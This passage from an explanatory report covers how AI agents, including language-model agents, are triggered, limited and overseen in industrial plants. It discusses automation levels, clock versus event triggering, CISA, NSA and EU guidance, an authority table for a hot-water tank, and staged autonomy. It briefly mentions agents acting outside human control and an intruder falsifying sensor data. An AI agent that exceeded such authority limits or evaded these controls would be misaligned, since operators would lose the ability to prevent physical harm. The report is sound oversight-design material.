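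The estimate needs many trials when n is close to 1. If 100 starting actions cause 90 further ones, the estimate is 0.9. With Poisson variation, the true value could be from about 0.7 to 1.1, so the test can't rule out a cascade that grows without limit. Ruling that out would take roughly 350 trials. Starting conditions also matter. The line that failed in 2011 had tripped harmlessly before, so engineers should include days with high demand, equipment out of service and little spare capacity in the trials.

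Calculations can find dangerous combinations before a full simulation. Albustami and Taha's method uses their ratio of voltage rise to relay margin to predict which plants will trip after a given event. In tests on four small standard grid models and one with 2,000 connection points, it identified every event that caused a second trip within the relays' response time. These tests were simulations, so the result depends on accurate relay settings. Where settings or measurements are missing, the method reports that it can't certify the plant as safe.

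Obtaining such data is a large part of the cost, because different companies may own the devices and consider their settings confidential. The Iberian investigation recommended, more broadly, that grid operators and power producers hold regular joint drills and be able to supply standard records within 24 hours of a major event. Agents add to the cost because each model update to one of them is a reason to repeat the tests on the whole group.

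## How trigger type sets autonomy, predictability and oversight

Before engineers test a group of agents together, they have to decide what each agent may do when triggered, which should depend partly on what triggered it. A level above 5.5 m is a definite reason for an agent to start work, but a high anomaly score may not indicate a real problem.

| Question | Threshold trigger | Anomaly trigger | Human-initiated trigger |
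|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what fixes the moment of action? | The process, by crossing a limit that an engineer chose | The process, as judged by a model of normal behaviour | A person |
| Can engineers predict and test it? | They can test the condition, but can't predict when the process will meet it | They can replay old records, but can't test every combination of readings | They can test who may ask for what, but can't predict most requests |
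| How often must a person attend? | Rarely, with good limits and timers | Often enough to sort out the false alarms | Every time |
| Who can explain the firing afterwards? | Any operator, from the reading and the limit | Usually a specialist, and often only in part | The person who asked |

An engineer can know what will make a trigger fire without being able to predict when it will fire. Nobody can predict when the tank's inlet valve will stick, but an engineer can feed the threshold trigger a level of 5.49 m, then 5.51 m, and confirm that it fires only at the higher one. An anomaly detector is much harder to test. If it reads ten measurements and each can take 100 distinguishable values, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, before counting earlier readings. Old records cover a tiny fraction of these, and engineers have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the detector.

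How much attention a trigger requires from people depends on its settings as much as on its type. An anomaly detector with a strict limit may interrupt them only a few times a day, while fixed limits can interrupt them far more often when one fault sets off many of them, as happened at the Toledo refinery.

When an anomaly detector triggers an agent, the reason can be hard to explain, because a neural network's score may not indicate a cause. CISA and its partner agencies say it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI models would be adequate for OT. They also recommend logging an agent's decisions under an identity separate from those of users and ordinary machines. If an agent used an operator's account, the log would record the agent's setpoint changes as the operator's.

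### Four stages of automation

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a widely used scheme for describing how much of a task a machine performs. It divides the task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting, and rates the automation of each stage separately. The scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving people.

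An agent on the tank might read every sensor and diagnose faults without help, so it would rate high on the first two stages. If it has to wait for approval before changing a setpoint, its decision rating is 5. The PLC then carries out the approved change automatically, so its action rating is high again. Calling the whole agent "semi-autonomous" would hide these differences.

None of the four ratings specifies what starts the work. Two agents could have identical ratings, yet one might run at every anomaly and produce 14 unnecessary diagnoses a day, while the other runs only when an operator asks for help. The designer therefore has to choose the trigger separately. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed the levels to change during operation, which they called adaptive automation, so a designer can make the levels depend on the trigger.

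Suppose the pump's vibration changes rhythm at 2 a.m. The anomaly trigger starts the agent, which reads the maintenance log, compares the pump's flow with its power use and records a worn bearing as the likely cause. It has no permission to change anything. At 8 a.m. an operator reads the diagnosis and asks the agent to run the pump at 70% until a mechanic arrives. The request includes a temporary permission that specifies the pump, the highest permitted speed and an expiry time. The PLC rejects any command from the agent that lacks such a permission.

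With this arrangement, someone who falsified the vibration data could cause a wrong diagnosis but couldn't use the agent to move the pump. The weakness is the six-hour delay between the diagnosis and the request. If the bearing could fail in that time, the pump also needs an automatic shutdown at a fixed vibration limit.

It is doubtful that such ratings can predict how well people will work with an agent. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with the researcher David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how those operators behave, and that the models' predictions can differ from real-life observations. They want research to focus on the problems that designers face instead of constrained, artificial situations. The four stages are still a useful checklist for a designer, but a plant has to test its chosen combination with its own operators.

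### Clocks, events and peak load

An agent can also start work at fixed times. Kopetz (2002), in *Time-Triggered Real-Time Computing*, argued for this approach in systems whose failure could be catastrophic, such as electronic brakes in cars. In this design, the computers share a synchronised clock, and every task starts at a time fixed in advance. The designers know the longest time each task can take and provide enough capacity for the specified peak load, even if every fault they have planned for occurs at once. The number of messages therefore stays the same in an emergency, and only their values change.

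In an event-driven system, the load depends on how often events occur. Designers have to guess that rate for normal operation and for peak load, and they base their tests on the guess. If a real emergency produces a different pattern of events, the tests are no longer good evidence that the system will meet its deadlines. At Milford Haven, for example, 275 alarms reached the operators in less than 11 minutes, which few designers would have guessed.

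Kopetz gives two further reasons for using a clock. A receiver can detect a missing message as soon as its scheduled time has passed, whereas silence in an event-driven system may mean only that nothing has happened. A clock-driven system is also easier to test because its tasks can run in fewer possible sequences. In an event-driven network, each added computer can lengthen the delay when all of them transmit at once. In Kopetz's illustration, a network works correctly with four computers but occasionally fails with five. Agents that share one language model could have the same problem.

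The main argument for event triggering is speed. Albert (2004), in *Comparison of Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Concepts with Regard to Distributed Control Systems*, points out that in a time-triggered system, a critical event such as excess temperature can occur just after its time slot and then has to wait a whole cycle. On an event-triggered network with no other traffic, Albert measured 0.774 milliseconds for one control unit to warn another and receive a reply. For the same exchange on a time-triggered network with a 1-millisecond cycle, Albert calculated an average of about 1.5 milliseconds.

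That comparison favours the event-driven network because the clock-driven schedule placed the second unit's slot before the first unit's, so every reply had to wait for the next cycle. When Albert added other messages, or gave the processor other work, the event-driven response times began to vary. The clock-driven network was slower, but its delay had a guaranteed upper limit.

Events also waste less work, since most scheduled checks in a healthy plant find nothing to do.

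A language-model agent needs more than a clock to be predictable, because Kopetz's argument requires a known maximum running time and a language model has none. Suppose one model serves ten tanks and starts a round of checks every ten minutes. A round takes 340 seconds at 34 seconds per tank, the average on the two-heater rig, but 730 seconds at 73 seconds per tank, the longest time on that rig, which is more than the ten minutes available. To keep each round within ten minutes, a designer could stop every calculation at 73 seconds, keep the previous setpoint if there is no answer, and give the model no more than eight tanks.

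Networks such as those Albert describes can combine both methods by leaving part of each clock cycle free for events. With only six tanks, the shared model would have 162 seconds left in each cycle, enough for two urgent events. The software would also need to interrupt routine work, because the stuck inlet valve leaves only 70 seconds for a response and a 73-second wait for a calculation to finish would already be too long.

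A clock trigger suits regular work whose timing matters little, such as adjusting the steam supply to save energy or reviewing a day's vibration records. An event trigger suits rare faults, provided the agent has a time limit and a fallback. Operators' requests are also events, though a routine request can wait for the next free slot. A danger that develops within seconds needs a safety trip rather than either kind of agent.

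### Official guidance since December 2025

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cybersecurity agency and their partners treats physical safety as a human responsibility. It recommends limiting AI's active control of OT without a person involved, because of safety and delay. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The NSA (2025) summary for plant operators adds that they should use AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

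The agencies are especially cautious about AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system is changing control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. Operators can therefore use triggers to oversee agents as well as to activate them.

They also recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. On the tank, the PLC might disconnect the agent and restore preset targets if the agent missed two deadlines in an hour, or if the water stayed more than 2 °C from its setpoint for ten minutes. A person should decide when to reconnect the agent, or control could switch back and forth between it and the PLC.

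The fallback can be conventional automation or manual operation, but few plants can run manually for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The tank's ordinary level and temperature loops are therefore a better first fallback than manual operation of the valves.

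Another recommendation is to push data out of the OT network to the AI system without giving it standing access to the network. If the connection allows only one-way transfer, the agent can study the tank's readings but can't command the PLC. This protects the plant and means a person inside it has to make every change. An agent that changes setpoints itself needs a narrow path back into the network, such as one through a separate safety program that checks every command, as in Joo and Kim's air-drying plant.

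Under the guidance, operators should compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. As the pump example showed, a supplier's accuracy figure is of little use without an estimate of how often the fault occurs in the operator's plant.

The agencies expect that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection for more sophisticated faults. This suggestion deserves more caution than they give it, because the detectors in Shi and colleagues' tests flagged many healthy readings as anomalous after normal behaviour had drifted. Anomaly detection should supplement fixed limits rather than replace them.

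The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies note that international AI standards mostly concern office IT. In May 2026, six agencies from five countries followed it with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which deals specifically with agents. The agencies ask organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, including removing tasks of little value. In CISA's (2026) summary, the main limit on authority is that no agent should have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. According to TechInformed, the document covers risks related to privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, system structure and accountability.

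*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten practices, also voluntary, for when such limits fail. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with agents that act outside human control.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such systems must keep logs and allow a person to oversee and stop them. An agent that keeps a district heating company's hot-water tank from overflowing would probably be high-risk, while one that only schedules the company's repairs probably would not. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late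 as December 2027.

### An authority table for the tank

Under most of this guidance, plants should limit an agent's authority but must work out the limits themselves. The table below gives one possible set of limits for the tank. "Log" means recording a finding for later review. "Advise" means proposing an action for a person to approve or carry out. "Act with veto" means acting after a countdown unless an operator objects. "Act" means acting at once, within fixed limits, and then informing the operator.

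| What woke the agent | Slow, reversible action: lower the water temperature by 1 °C | Quick, reversible action: speed up the pump within 70 seconds | Irreversible action: send the batch to waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from an authorised operator | Act | Act | Advise |
| Threshold, confirmed by a second sensor | Act with veto | Act | Advise |
| Threshold, one sensor only | Advise | Leave to the safety trip | Advise |
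| Anomaly, cause confirmed by a separate measurement | Act with veto | Leave to the safety trip | Advise |
| Anomaly, cause unknown | Log | Leave to the safety trip | Log |

In this table, confidence is based on independent measurements rather than the agent's own estimate, because language models judge their own accuracy poorly. The safety trip stays active whatever the agent is doing, and the agent may not change or reset it in any row.

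After a confirmed threshold trigger, the agent has more freedom to change pump speed than temperature, because pump speed must change too quickly for an operator to review it first. This is acceptable only because a pump speed change is easy to reverse and the PLC limits its size and duration. Temperature changes slowly enough for an operator to veto the action.

A confirmed anomaly doesn't justify the same quick action, because engineers have not tested a response to that pattern. If the anomaly keeps recurring from the same cause, they can define a threshold for it and test a response. The anomaly then moves up to the row for confirmed thresholds.

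The stuck inlet valve is a hard test of the table because the water reaches the safety trip 100 seconds after the trigger fires. If the agent takes 34 seconds to propose a faster pump speed and an operator takes three minutes to review it, approval comes 114 seconds after the trip. A 30-second veto period would end at 64 seconds, just within the 70-second limit, but if the agent took 41 seconds, the period would end at 71 seconds, just over the limit.

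According to the table, the agent may act at once if a second level sensor agrees. The water-balance check from the discussion of false data could also confirm the level, but it needs a minute of readings. If the check started only when the trigger fired, the agent would finish at 94 seconds, too late to prevent the trip. Running the check continuously would avoid this delay, because the water takes 100 seconds to rise from 5.0 m to 5.5 m and the check would already have a result.

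Now suppose an intruder makes one sensor jump from 5.0 m to 5.5 m. The second sensor still reads 5.0 m, so the agent leaves the pump alone. The protection system has its own sensor and doesn't trip either. If the valve really is stuck and the second sensor has failed, the agent also does nothing, and the protection system shuts off the water at 6.0 m, which stops production but prevents an overflow.

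This test also shows that a fast agent is useful only if the right response depends on a diagnosis. If a stuck inlet valve were the only possible cause of the rising level, a PLC could speed up the pump within a second of the trigger, without a model. But a blocked outlet, for example, could also raise the level, and running faster against the blockage could damage the pump.

"Leave to the safety trip" is possible only where a trip exists. The tank has trips for high water and high temperature but none for a worn bearing. For each quick action in the table, the designer has to check that a fixed protection covers the danger if the agent does nothing.

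### Advice only, or autonomy in stages

Some engineers and security specialists would remove every "act" entry from the table and limit agents to advice, at least for now. An agent's mistake then has no physical effect unless a person accepts the advice. Responsibility is also clearer, and one-way data transfer can enforce the limit without relying on the agent to obey it. Xia and colleagues likewise suggested that a supervisor approve each proposal on their production line.

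Supporters of staged autonomy would start the same way but then let agents carry out a growing list of actions. In Atos' *Securing agentic AI in OT and critical infrastructure*, an agent at first only reads data and makes recommendations. It may later carry out approved actions with limited, reversible effects, and eventually act alone on narrow, tested tasks with a safe fallback. Atos, a technology company with an OT security business, argues that requiring approval for everything could make an agent too slow to be useful. It also warns that too much automation makes it unclear who is responsible and lets unsafe behaviour spread faster than people can respond.

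The best argument for stages is that advice takes up an operator's limited attention, just as approval does. Approval fatigue may lead an operator who receives too many proposals to accept them with little thought. The agent then has nearly as much influence as one that acts alone, even though a person is recorded as the decision-maker. If code enforced a narrow temperature range, the operator would have more time for decisions such as whether to discard a batch.

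It is harder to decide when an agent is ready for each new stage. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its proposals are wrong, engineers would need about 300 proposals in a row without an error. An agent that proposes a steam setting every ten minutes could reach that number in 50 hours, but two days of similar weather and demand would be a weak test. An agent that responds to a twice-yearly fault would need 150 years. Engineers would also have reason to restart the count after any major change to the model.

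Staged autonomy therefore works best for frequent, slow and reversible actions, where experience accumulates quickly and mistakes do little harm. For these actions, it seems safer than asking an overloaded operator to approve every change. For rare emergencies, most of the evidence has to come from simulations, which include only the faults that engineers thought of. The case for limiting agents to advice is much stronger in these emergencies, with fixed rules and safety trips handling whatever can't wait for a person.

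### Agents in plants in 2026

According to *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), most industrial deployments are still in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor equipment, compare its performance with thresholds and expected patterns, and flag anomalies for people to review. Krans and Idzikowski work for ACS, which designs and builds industrial control systems. They give no survey or count of plants, so their account is an informed impression.

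In a use case described as typical, an agent notices that a machine's failures depend on how many cycles it has completed rather than on elapsed time. The agent recommends changing the maintenance schedule to match, and an operator examines the pattern and decides whether to make the change. A slow, reversible decision like this is a good first task for an agent because nothing goes wrong if the operator takes a week to answer.

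Krans and Idzikowski expect agents' recommendations to be tested next in simulations of the plant, with engineers reviewing the results before anything changes in the real one. The first autonomous actions would come in narrow processes with reliable models and limited consequences. They expect agents to rewrite control logic in real time only in the longer term, and human oversight to remain in hazardous plants however well an agent performs in validation. A mathematical model that works in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes, when a mistake would do the most harm.

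A plant may contain AI that it never officially deployed. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules for how those tools may interact with critical systems. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices are also sold with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They expect future devices to use AI to modify control. An authority table can't cover agents that nobody knows about, so the agencies recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and negotiating contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the plant's operators switch them off.
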